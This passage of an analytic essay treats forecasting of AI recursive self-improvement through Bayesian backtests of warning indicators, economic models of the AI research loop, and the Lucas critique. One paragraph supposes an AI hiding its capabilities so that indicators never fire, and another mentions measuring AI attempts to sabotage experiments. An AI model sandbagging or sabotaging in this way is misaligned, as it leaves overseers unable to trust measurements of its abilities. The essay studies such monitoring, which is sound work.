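The individual cases are more mixed. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. This is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky had in mind, and someone who followed only the crossing record would have had no warning. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have forecast the jump that came with missiles. A rocket fast enough to cross an ocean would have to be far faster than any plane. In both cases weaker versions came first, but they appeared in a different series from the one that jumped.

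The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. Grace notes that the *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of trend if British warship sizes followed an exponential, but 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. She also found that the growth rate changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern holds for AI, growth rates measured before a jump will be least reliable just after it.

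### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a standard statistical method for letting old cases inform a new one without treating them as identical. Suppose a tester wants to know an indicator's hit rate separately for scale-ups and for new training methods. Each group has few cases, so estimating each rate from its own data gives noisy answers, but combining the groups hides any real difference. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups, and moves it further the more alike the groups are. *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) traces the idea back to Laplace and Gauss. Animal breeders were using it by the 1950s, when the statistician Charles Stein gave it a stronger theoretical basis.

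In the simplest version, the estimate for a group is

*w* × (the group's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (the average of all groups), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*).

Here τ² is the variance between groups, σ² is the variance within a group and *n* is the number of cases in the group. If the groups hardly differ, τ² and *w* are both close to zero, and every group gets nearly the same estimate. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) also describes how the estimates move closer together as the groups vary less.

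An event that has never happened is a group with no cases, so *n* and *w* are both zero and the estimate comes entirely from the other groups. If the hit rates for three kinds of past jump, each from plenty of data, were 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, the best guess for a fourth kind would be 0.75, with a plausible range from about 0.4 to 1. If the three rates were closer together, at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76, the range would narrow to a few points but the best guess would stay the same. The probability of an alarm before a single event depends only on the best guess, so simple partial pooling does not discount the past record.

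That works only if nothing known in advance distinguishes the new group from the others, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Sceptics deny that recursive self-improvement meets this condition.

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they add patients from an old trial to the comparison group of a new one, because the new patients may differ in some unknown way. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) compares several solutions, including a "robust mixture prior". This prior assigns some probability to the old data applying in full and the rest to their not applying at all. If they don't apply, every response rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the expected rate is 0.5.

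### A worked calculation

The same method works for a warning indicator. In an invented example covering 30 past periods, an indicator fired in 8 of the 10 that contained a familiar jump and in 3 of the 20 quiet ones. If every hit rate was equally likely before the backtest, the estimated hit rate afterward is the number of hits plus one, divided by the number of jumps plus two, or (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75.

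The false-alarm rate depends on which event the indicator is meant to forecast. For familiar jumps, the same rule gives 4/22, or about 0.18. But if the event is recursive self-improvement, it happened in none of the 30 periods, so all 11 alarms were false, including the eight that were correct for familiar jumps. The rate is then 12/32, or 0.375.

Let *t* be the probability that the hit rate transfers to the new event. If it doesn't transfer, the hit rate is 0.5. The expected hit rate is then 0.75*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*). Suppose also that the forecaster gives the new event a 5 per cent chance of beginning in the coming period. By Bayes' rule, the probability after an alarm is

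(0.05 × hit rate) / (0.05 × hit rate + 0.95 × 0.375).

When *t* is 1, this is 0.0375/0.394, or 9.5 per cent. If the indicator gives no signal, the forecaster instead uses the chance of a miss (1 minus the hit rate) and the chance of correctly giving no signal (0.625).

| Probability of transfer, *t* | Expected hit rate | Probability of the event after an alarm | Probability after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
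| 1 | 0.75 | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.575 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.6% | 4.0% |

Using the false-alarm rate of 0.18 with *t* at 1 would give a probability of 17.8 per cent after an alarm, which would be right only if a familiar jump in the coming period could be ruled out. In this example, wrongly ruling out familiar jumps matters more than doubts about transfer. Correcting that mistake lowers the probability from 17.8 to 9.5 per cent, while reducing *t* from 1 to 0.3 lowers it only from 9.5 to 7.5. An indicator that is good at spotting familiar jumps will keep going off for them, and more often if spending on chips makes them more frequent.

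In the bottom row of the table, *t* is zero and the past hits are given no weight, yet an alarm still raises the probability from 5 to 6.6 per cent. This happens only because the assumed hit rate of 0.5 is higher than the false-alarm rate of 0.375. Someone who knew nothing about how the indicator would respond to the new event could just as reasonably assume that it would fire as often as it does at any other time. The hit rate would then also be 0.375, and an alarm would leave the probability at 5 per cent.

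Even lower values are possible. Suppose transfer fails only when an AI system hides what it can do, so that the indicator never fires. With *t* at 0.3, the expected hit rate is then 0.225, which is below the false-alarm rate. An alarm therefore lowers the probability to 3.1 per cent, and the absence of one raises it to 6.1 per cent. Under this assumption, an alarm raises the probability only if *t* is above one half.

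The result depends on how we discount old observations. Bennett and colleagues also discuss the power prior, which counts each old observation as a fraction of one. At a weight of 0.3, 8 hits in 10 become 2.4 hits in 3, and the estimated hit rate is 3.4/5, or 0.68. The probability after an alarm is then 8.7 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the mixture with *t* at 0.3. The mixture is closer to the sceptics' worry because it allows for the possibility that old jumps are evidence about something else, whereas the power prior treats them as weaker evidence about the same hit rate.

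### Is a failed backtest more informative than a passed one?

If failing a backtest would lower a forecaster's confidence that an indicator can spot new events, passing it must raise that confidence. This is because confidence before the test has to equal the average of the confidence after a pass and the confidence after a failure, each weighted by its probability. A failure does lower confidence, since an indicator that can't spot familiar jumps will hardly spot strange ones. So, strictly speaking, it can't be right that a failed backtest shows a lot about new events and a passed one shows nothing.

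The two effects can be very unequal. Suppose an indicator has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and a forecaster is 40 per cent confident that it will work for a new event. If a failure would cut that confidence to 10 per cent, a pass would raise it only to about 43 per cent. Passes should be common in practice, because people tend to propose indicators after looking at the data they later test them on. So the compromise is partly true, but it depends on how easy the test was.

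It also depends on how the indicator failed. Suppose it had fired in 15 of the 20 quiet periods instead of 3. Its false-alarm rate for the new event would be 24/32, or 0.75, the same as its hit rate, so an alarm would give no evidence that the event was coming, even with *t* at 1. False alarms count against an indicator whether or not its hit rate transfers, as long as future quiet periods resemble past ones.

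An alarm that missed every past jump can still be useful for an unprecedented event. Suppose an alarm is set to go off when AI systems do half of all AI research. It would have missed all ten past jumps, but it would also have given no false alarms in 30 periods, which makes its false-alarm rate for recursive self-improvement 1/32, or about 0.03. If its hit rate for the new event is 0.5, an alarm raises the probability from 5 to 46 per cent. Even with a hit rate of 0.1, the probability rises to 14 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the successful indicator with full transfer. However, a broken sensor would have the same record, so this alarm is useful only if there is a good reason to expect it to go off for the new event.

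### Where does *t* come from?

The most serious objection to this approach is that the result depends mostly on *t*, a judgement of how closely the unprecedented event resembles past ones, which is what the sceptics were disputing. This is clearest when the hit rate without transfer is 0.375, the same as the false-alarm rate, because an alarm then multiplies the odds of the event by exactly 1 + *t*. From the same 30 periods, someone who sets *t* at 0.9 gets a probability of 9.1 per cent, while someone who sets it at 0.1 gets 5.5 per cent.

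Medical statisticians often have to guess too when they use a related model in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients at once. According to *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, they seldom have good evidence on whether a group resembles the others, and the usual suggestion is to set the probability that it does at 0.5. But results from patients in the new trial soon come in, and the statisticians use them to revise that probability. With an event that has never happened, nothing corrects a bad guess until the event happens.

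Testers can do better than guess by holding out a whole kind of jump. An ordinary backtest sets aside some periods but usually leaves others of the same kind in the data, so the indicator is never tested on an unfamiliar kind. Researchers who use machine learning to look for new materials have run into this problem. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?*, argue that standard tests overestimate how well models will discover materials. They introduced a test that groups similar materials into clusters, trains the model without one cluster and checks its predictions for that cluster.

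The difference can be large for superconductors. *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction* (2026) applies this test to models that predict the temperature at which a material starts to superconduct. For the cuprates, the family behind the 1987 jump, the models scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect when the training data included other cuprates. When it included none, the predictions failed badly because the models applied the temperature scale of conventional superconductors to materials that don't follow it. Predictions for the iron-based family failed in the same way when that family was withheld. In both cases, the training data contained no materials close in composition to the withheld ones.

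An earlier experiment had a slightly better result. In *Deep Learning Model for Finding New Superconductors* (2018), models trained only on conventional superconductors identified an average of 12 cuprates as superconductors, and adding iron-based materials to the training data raised that to 17. Models trained only on iron-based materials found none. Recognizing that a material superconducts is easier than predicting its temperature, and perhaps models can do the easier task more reliably on unfamiliar kinds of material. If so, an indicator might reliably show that something unusual was happening in AI research without giving a useful estimate of its speed.

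For AI, a tester could sort past jumps into kinds, such as scale-ups, new model designs and new training methods. The reasoning models of 2024 would be an obvious group to hold out. The tester would set the indicator's threshold using all the kinds but one, measure its hit rate on the one left out, and repeat this for each kind. The share of kinds on which the hit rate held up would be an estimate of *t*. According to *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022), a poor score on such a test may only mean that removing a large cluster left too little data. To check for this, the tester could remove the same number of jumps at random and see whether the score falls as far.

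Trial statisticians have developed more refined methods for borrowing from past data. *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing* describes how to calculate the probability of borrowing based on how closely the results of past groups matched one another. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* compares the side effects of several drugs in two populations to estimate how well results in the first predict results in the second. A forecaster could similarly check how many different indicators kept working from one kind of jump to the next, and some economic models already learn from past breaks in this way.

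Forecasters have only a few kinds of AI jump on which to test an indicator. If an indicator worked for three kinds out of four, the estimate of *t* would be 4/6, or 0.67, but anything from about 0.34 to 0.92 would be plausible. Even if it worked for every kind, that would show only that it keeps working when human researchers change what they do. Failure would be harder to dismiss. If an indicator that had worked for scale-ups stopped working when researchers changed the training method, a forecaster would need a very good reason to trust it after AI had replaced the researchers.

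## The case for testing the causes behind an indicator

The third view of past records relies on causes rather than counts of hits and misses. An unprecedented event may consist of everyday steps. If forecasters can measure each step, they can work out whether the steps together would produce the event. Forecasts of huge asteroid impacts and Fermi's prediction for the first reactor rest on similar reasoning.

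In recursive self-improvement, better AI does more of the research, more research produces better training methods, and better methods produce better AI. A benchmark trend shows only the combined result of these steps.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how misleading the trend can be. The model uses the ratio of how strongly one generation of AI boosts work on the next to how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio is above one, small improvements grow from generation to generation. In the simplest version, extra money or staff speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. A loop that has only just begun to amplify also looks ordinary. If the ratio is 1.1 and an improvement takes half a year to speed up research, an extra improvement can grow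 by at most 21 per cent a year, whatever the company spends.

### How strong must the loop be?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents AI research as a graph. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and is labelled with an elasticity, the percentage change in the effect that follows from a one per cent change in the cause. The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.

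Two paths lead from efficiency back to the speed at which it improves. On the direct path, past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. On the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds more improvements. To get the strength of the whole loop, one multiplies the elasticities along each path and adds the paths together. With staff and chips held constant, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

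(direct feedback) + (effect of capability on the speed of improvement) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

This total acts like the exponent in dA/dt = A^1.1, the toy equation whose curve went to infinity. If the total is exactly 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. Above 1, that percentage rises as efficiency rises, and below 1 it falls, though progress continues. In industries from farming to semiconductors, direct feedback is well below 1, which is why they need more and more researchers to keep up the same pace.

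To connect the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and chips for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three factors:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the effect of effort on the speed of improvement, divided by one minus the direct feedback.

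With invented values of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three factors, the product is 0.81, so any boost from AI dies away. If the 1.5 comes from an effort elasticity of 0.75 and a direct feedback of 0.5, the total in the first formula is 0.905, and the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a fifth by the time efficiency has grown tenfold. If better AI tools raise the second factor from 0.6 to 0.8, the product becomes 1.08 and the total 1.04. Over the same tenfold gain, the growth rate then rises by about a tenth, with no new staff or chips and no dramatic change in any of the three factors.

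The same arithmetic makes the threshold hard to locate. If the standard error on each factor is 1.5-fold in either direction and the errors are independent, the standard error on the product is about twofold. An estimate of 0.81 would then be compatible with anything from 0.4 to 1.6, and the true value would have a nearly 40 per cent chance of exceeding 1.

### The estimates for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the effect of efficiency on capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. A tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more ECI points. They assume that a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as the same gain in compute, which gives a value of 6.5 for the effect.

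They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The result is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and growth of 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

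If efficiency triples, capability rises by about seven ECI points. Each point adds 9 per cent to research effort, so effort becomes about 1.9 times as large. But with a return to research of 1, effort must also triple for efficiency to keep growing at the same pace. Companies have to make up the shortfall by hiring people and buying chips, as they have been doing.

The product of the three factors is about 0.56, but it is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress of threefold a year for the first stage of training and 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for the whole process. The self-reported productivity gains they list range from 1.4-fold to fourfold. The table applies their formula to several combinations of these estimates, with growth in research inputs kept at threefold a year.

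| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI doubles productivity | Loop strength if AI quadruples it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

So one combination of published figures puts the loop over the threshold. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower every number in the table. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

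A second way of estimating the missing factor gives a much lower answer. Older work on the trade-off between better models and more copies implies that one ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying that by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. Nobody outside the companies knows this share. If it is 10 per cent, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Even using the 30 per cent figure, the share would have to exceed half to reach the threshold. The two estimates differ so much that there is good reason not to rely on either.

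Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be strengthening. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so the recent figure could be higher. If each of the first twelve points had added 4 per cent and each of the last four 26 per cent, the total would still be fourfold, but the loop would already be well past the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calibration also leaves out a slower loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips.

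### Acceleration in some things and not others

Warnings based on a single number for capability can mislead, because some capabilities may accelerate while others don't. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed the loop of AI improving AI. AI could therefore get better at optimising code ever faster while its effect on economic output barely changed. Someone watching for Nordhaus's 20 per cent growth would miss this acceleration, while an indicator based on coding tests might wrongly suggest that a general transformation was coming. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in algorithms must keep carrying over to them.

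The loop can also run fast for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two necessary parts with equal costs, and AI speeds up only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that part makes the whole process only 1.8 times as efficient. A further 1 per cent gain in that part then raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think that uneven AI skills are likely to cause them. An indicator that correctly registered a strong loop could therefore be wrong within months.

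### Davidson's three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into slightly different stages. Higher capability yields more research labour, more labour yields more total research effort, and more effort yields higher capability. The first two stages split the factor that Cunningham and colleagues found hardest to measure, and the third combines their other two factors.

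Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, revised his view of each stage in November 2026, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. Capability rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress over that period, and he would have expected that rise to add far less labour.

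He changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. Progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. It leaves open the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. (Six days earlier, Davidson had written that the evidence ruled the strong views out.)

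Davidson raised his estimate for the third stage a little, because some of the faster progress seems to have come from AI research getting easier. The estimates for the stages depend on one another, since if AI did not supply the extra labour, the faster progress must have come from a stronger third stage or from a surge in hiring or experiments. Overall, he thinks an acceleration has become more likely but "could still go either way".

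The surge in experiments is a real possibility. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. In one formula he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone then speeds progress up 1.46-fold, while doubling both speeds it up twofold. An observer who credits the whole doubling to labour will overestimate the strength of the second stage.

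### Which measures track which link?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures. Four, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments, concern only human oversight. The other ten can be matched to Davidson's stages as follows.

| Stage | Proposed measures | A weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to research labour | Tests on AI research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; staff surveys; how researchers spend their time; AI's part in major decisions; what AI may do without approval; number of researchers | Headcount may keep rising until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable |
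| Labour to total effort | How companies divide their computing power; share of research spending that goes on compute | Companies may consider these figures sensitive |
| Effort to capability | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Doesn't show whether people, AI or bigger training runs caused the fall |

Most of these measures record how much automation there is, but the loop depends on how much each further gain in capability adds. A survey that finds a fourfold speed-up gives only a level. To estimate an elasticity, a company would have to ask comparable staff the same questions about successive models. Surveys also have methodological problems. METR (2026) gave little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

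In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that doesn't rely on opinions, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which human researchers become better value than AI agents. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced gains that disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but after more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between $0 and $3,000. The agents found the easy improvements quickly and then ran out, so doubling their running time did not double the gain.

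The Decoder notes that METR did not test the models released soon afterwards, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the figures are already out of date. The more lasting result may be that the horizon becomes undefined if agents no longer fall behind people at large budgets, because the two cost curves then never cross. METR says that if agents kept up in this way across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions, including Cotra's parity milestone. A forecaster could watch the horizon lengthen long before then.

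### Numbers from the old regime

All these estimates come from a period in which people ran the research. For example, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can substitute for computing power, using data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Even a precise estimate would describe human researchers, who may need more or fewer experiments than AI researchers.

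The sceptics' problem of transfer therefore also arises within the model. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and chips into one measure of effort, which assumes that all three interact with existing knowledge in the same way. They say this lets them use the history of human research to predict the effects of AI research, a step that a sceptic can reject while accepting every arrow in the graph.

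Another weakness is that dividing growth in efficiency by growth in effort gives the correct return to research only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. The model's equations imply that the true return is higher than this ratio when growth is speeding up. The shortcut would therefore understate the loop during an acceleration, when accuracy matters most.

The link from efficiency to capability may depend on what companies have been trying to do. Work cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. If better algorithms help only at larger scale, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. But companies may have found such algorithms because they expected to keep buying chips. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would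 have a reason to look for algorithms that help without more chips. The link might therefore not be the kind of parameter Robert Lucas asked economists for, one that stays the same when incentives change.

Nobody knows whether the errors lead to overestimates or underestimates. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes "endogenous dampening", in which a huge supply of AI workers makes each additional one less useful because some tasks still need people. Automating those tasks fast enough can offset the dampening. Cunningham and colleagues expect that capability's effect on research has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

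### What repeated measurement repairs

Gradual drift is the easiest of these problems to handle. A company that re-estimates each factor with every new model doesn't have to assume that last year's value still holds. In the invented example, the company would see the second factor pass 0.7 on its way from 0.6 to 0.8, while the product was still at 0.945. It would also know which link had changed. If chips were short, for instance, extra labour should add less and less to total effort, even while benchmark scores were still climbing.

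This works only if the factors change slowly relative to how often they are measured. The effects of a new model on research take months to appear, and an estimate averaged over several models takes even longer. If one release automated the last task that needed people, the product of the factors could pass 1 between two measurements. Even frequent measurement would detect the change only after it happened.

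Measuring more often doesn't reveal a link that is missing from the graph. In Burtsev's model, companies that are each below the threshold can be above it together. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.8 and gain 0.3 from each other's advances. Their joint ratio is 1.1, but neither would find this by measuring only itself. An outside body would need figures from both, which companies do not readily publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

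Experiments could test causes in a way that repeated observation can't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. To save money, they add, a company could use AI labour in place of human labour. That would also produce estimates from research done by AI, years before AI did all of the research. But human-run projects would still supply ideas to the few automated teams and check their results, so the findings would be less informative about a company without those projects.

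## Do measured relations survive a change of regime? The Lucas critique and structural breaks

Macroeconomists have argued since the 1970s about whether relations measured under one regime still hold under the next. They call a lasting change in such a relation a structural break. There are two rival accounts of why breaks ruin forecasts. One is that people change their behaviour because policy has changed. The other is that an average or a growth rate shifts, for whatever reason, and forecasters keep predicting the old one. An AI indicator could fail in either way, and the two failures would look different to an observer.

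### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that wages in Britain from 1861 to 1957 had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found similar relations between unemployment and price inflation, and called the downward-sloping line the Phillips curve. According to Bryan's *The Great Inflation*, a history of US monetary policy from 1965 to 1982, policymakers generally believed that they could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting modestly higher inflation.

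Edmund Phelps warned in 1967, and Milton Friedman in 1968, that higher inflation would not keep unemployment down for long. Workers and firms would learn to expect the higher inflation and allow for it in wages and prices, and unemployment would go back up unless inflation rose further still. In 1964, US inflation was about 1 per cent and unemployment 5 per cent. Ten years later inflation was above 12 per cent and unemployment above 7, and by the summer of 1980 they were roughly 14.5 and 7.5 per cent. In *Falling Behind the Curve*, Levin and Taylor (2009) used surveys and market data to show that long-run inflation expectations also rose markedly between 1965 and 1969 and again from 1977 to 1980.

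In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained how the curve could fit old data so well and still be useless to a government. In his model, producers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. If their price goes up, customers may want more of the product, which is a reason to make more, or all prices may be rising, which isn't. Producers guess from experience, so they increase output only when inflation is higher than they expected:

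output above trend = *b* × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2 per cent for so long that everyone expects 2. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable line, output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1, and may advise the government that 6 per cent inflation would keep output 2 per cent above trend permanently. If the government follows this advice, the line becomes 0.5 × inflation − 3 once producers expect 6 per cent, and output returns to trend with inflation at 6 per cent instead of 2.

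The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, *b* depends on how much of the variation in a producer's price comes from its own market rather than from the whole economy. If both sources vary equally, producers attribute half of any unexpected price change to their own market. If a more erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, they attribute only a quarter to it, and *b* falls by half.

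Economists had added past inflation to their equations to check whether the trade-off was permanent, but this test fails too. Suppose that 60 per cent of any change in inflation normally carries over into the next year. The equation will then show a long-run effect of 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.2 per cent more output for each point of inflation, when the true long-run effect is zero.

### What a good forecasting record is worth

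The general argument takes only two equations. Economists had described the economy as

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance),

where θ stands for a set of fixed numbers that they estimated from past data. Lucas pointed out that policy follows some rule, whose settings he called λ, and that people decide how to behave in the light of that rule. The numbers are therefore not fixed but depend on the rule:

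next state = F(current state, policy, θ(λ), chance).

In the inflation example, λ is the average inflation rate that the government produces, and the constant in the line is −0.5λ. Data from a single rule show θ at only one value of λ. From a thousand years of inflation around 2 per cent, an economist could estimate the constant of −1 very precisely, but could not learn that it would be −3 under a policy that produced average inflation of 6 per cent.

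Lucas called the short-term forecasting success of the big economic models unquestioned and expected it to improve. But he noticed that forecasters achieved it by refitting their equations often and shifting the constants whenever recent errors all went the same way, which suggested that the numbers in the equations were drifting. If a slope of 0.5 drifts at random by about 0.05 a quarter, the drift hardly affects next quarter's forecast. But random drift grows with the square root of time, so after 100 quarters the typical change is 0.5, as large as the slope itself. Lucas concluded that a model's short-term accuracy is no evidence that it can predict the results of a new policy.

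Lucas's argument is close to the sceptical argument about AI indicators, but it includes a specific reason to expect the old relation to fail and an estimate of how much that reason can matter. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit firms expected to be brief could have about seven times the effect of one they expected to be permanent, because firms would rush to buy equipment while the credit lasted. For a credit available for one year after an average of five years without it, the ratio was about 4.5.

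### Did the relations really break this way?

Historians disagree about how far governments ever acted on the Phillips curve. James Forder found scarcely any evidence that the supposed trade-off encouraged inflationary policy, according to *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, the University of Oxford's summary of his book. Goodhart (2018), in *Book Review*, was not fully persuaded, but remembered that nobody in the British civil service of the 1960s proposed raising inflation to reduce unemployment. Officials started from the level of unemployment they considered acceptable, and if that implied too much inflation, they turned to wage and price controls. Bryan also blames US inflation partly on oil shocks and on overestimates of how much the economy could produce. The 1970s are therefore better as an illustration of the Lucas critique than as a test of it, because it is unclear how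 much policy relied on the curve and inflation had other causes.

A cleaner test came in October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve abruptly changed how it fought inflation. If relations depend on the policy rule, those estimated before that month should have shifted after it. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence of one on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. This makes sense because long-term rates depend directly on what bond traders think the central bank will do, while many wages and prices take time to adjust.

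### Shifts in averages

The Oxford econometrician David Hendry thinks the critique explains very few actual forecasting failures. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) divides the errors of a standard forecasting model into eight parts, which include poor estimates, bad data, missing variables and changes in how variables respond to one another. Most of these make forecasts noisier. An unanticipated shift in an average or a growth rate is the main cause of large errors that repeat in the same direction period after period.

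A small example shows the difference. Say a forecaster uses the equation

growth = 3 + 0.5 × (*x* − the average of *x*).

If the response changes from 0.5 to −0.5, forecasts are 2 points too high when *x* is 2 above its average and 2 points too low when *x* is 2 below, so the errors cancel over time. If instead the constant falls from 3 to 1, every forecast is 2 points too high until somebody corrects the model.

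Changes in responses can also be hard to detect. Hendry simulated a two-variable economy for 120 periods and, halfway through, reversed the sign of three of the four numbers that linked one period to the next. Standard tests for a break detected the change in fewer than a quarter of the runs at best. A model fitted to the whole period mixed the two regimes, so its estimate of a policy's effect could have the wrong sign. Similarly, an AI indicator's relation to the event of interest might reverse while forecasts of the indicator itself stayed as accurate as before.

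Hendry also questions whether people respond to policy in the way the critique requires. In a world of sudden shifts, nobody can know the true rule, so sensible people use simple methods, such as expecting the latest change to continue, and they can keep using them when policy changes. Suppose that producers in the inflation example expect inflation to be whatever it was last year. The relation is then output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − last year's inflation). When inflation goes from 2 to 6 per cent and stays there, output rises 2 per cent above trend for one year and then returns to trend, and the equation is right in both years. An economist who had fitted this equation would have seen no break and would have known that the gain was temporary.

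This defence would fail if the government raised inflation by two points every year, because these producers would be wrong in the same direction every time and would presumably find a better method. Hendry allows for such cases, which he calls "gear changes", a term he takes from an earlier writer.

His evidence against the Lucas mechanism is weaker than it looks. He cites a survey of the research that found little sign of the mechanism in practice, but his own simulation shows, as he concedes, that economists could easily miss it. The two accounts also overlap. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, finds that most of the sudden shifts in Britain's growth rate since the war coincided with major changes in economic policy, to which people might well have adapted. He does show convincingly that shifts in averages cause most of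 the damage to forecasts, whatever moved the averages.

### When an index speeds up

This diagnosis is useful because forecasters can recover from a shifted average without understanding why it shifted. For example, an index of AI capability might rise by 15 points a year for a long time, reach 115, and then rise by 30 points a year. One forecaster extends the old trend from 115. Another adds the latest yearly change to the latest value, a rule that Hendry recommends as robust to breaks.

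| Years after the break | Index | Old trend | Miss | Latest change carried forward | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 145 | 130 | 15 | 130 | 15 |
| 2 | 175 | 145 | 30 | 175 | 0 |

Both forecasters make the same error at the break. After that, the first forecaster's errors grow steadily and the second's forecasts are exactly right, though neither knows why the index sped up. Part of the second forecaster's advantage comes from starting again at the latest value. Someone who did that but kept the old slope would miss by 15 points every year. In warning-indicator terms, the rule lets a forecaster detect the break after a year but not anticipate it.

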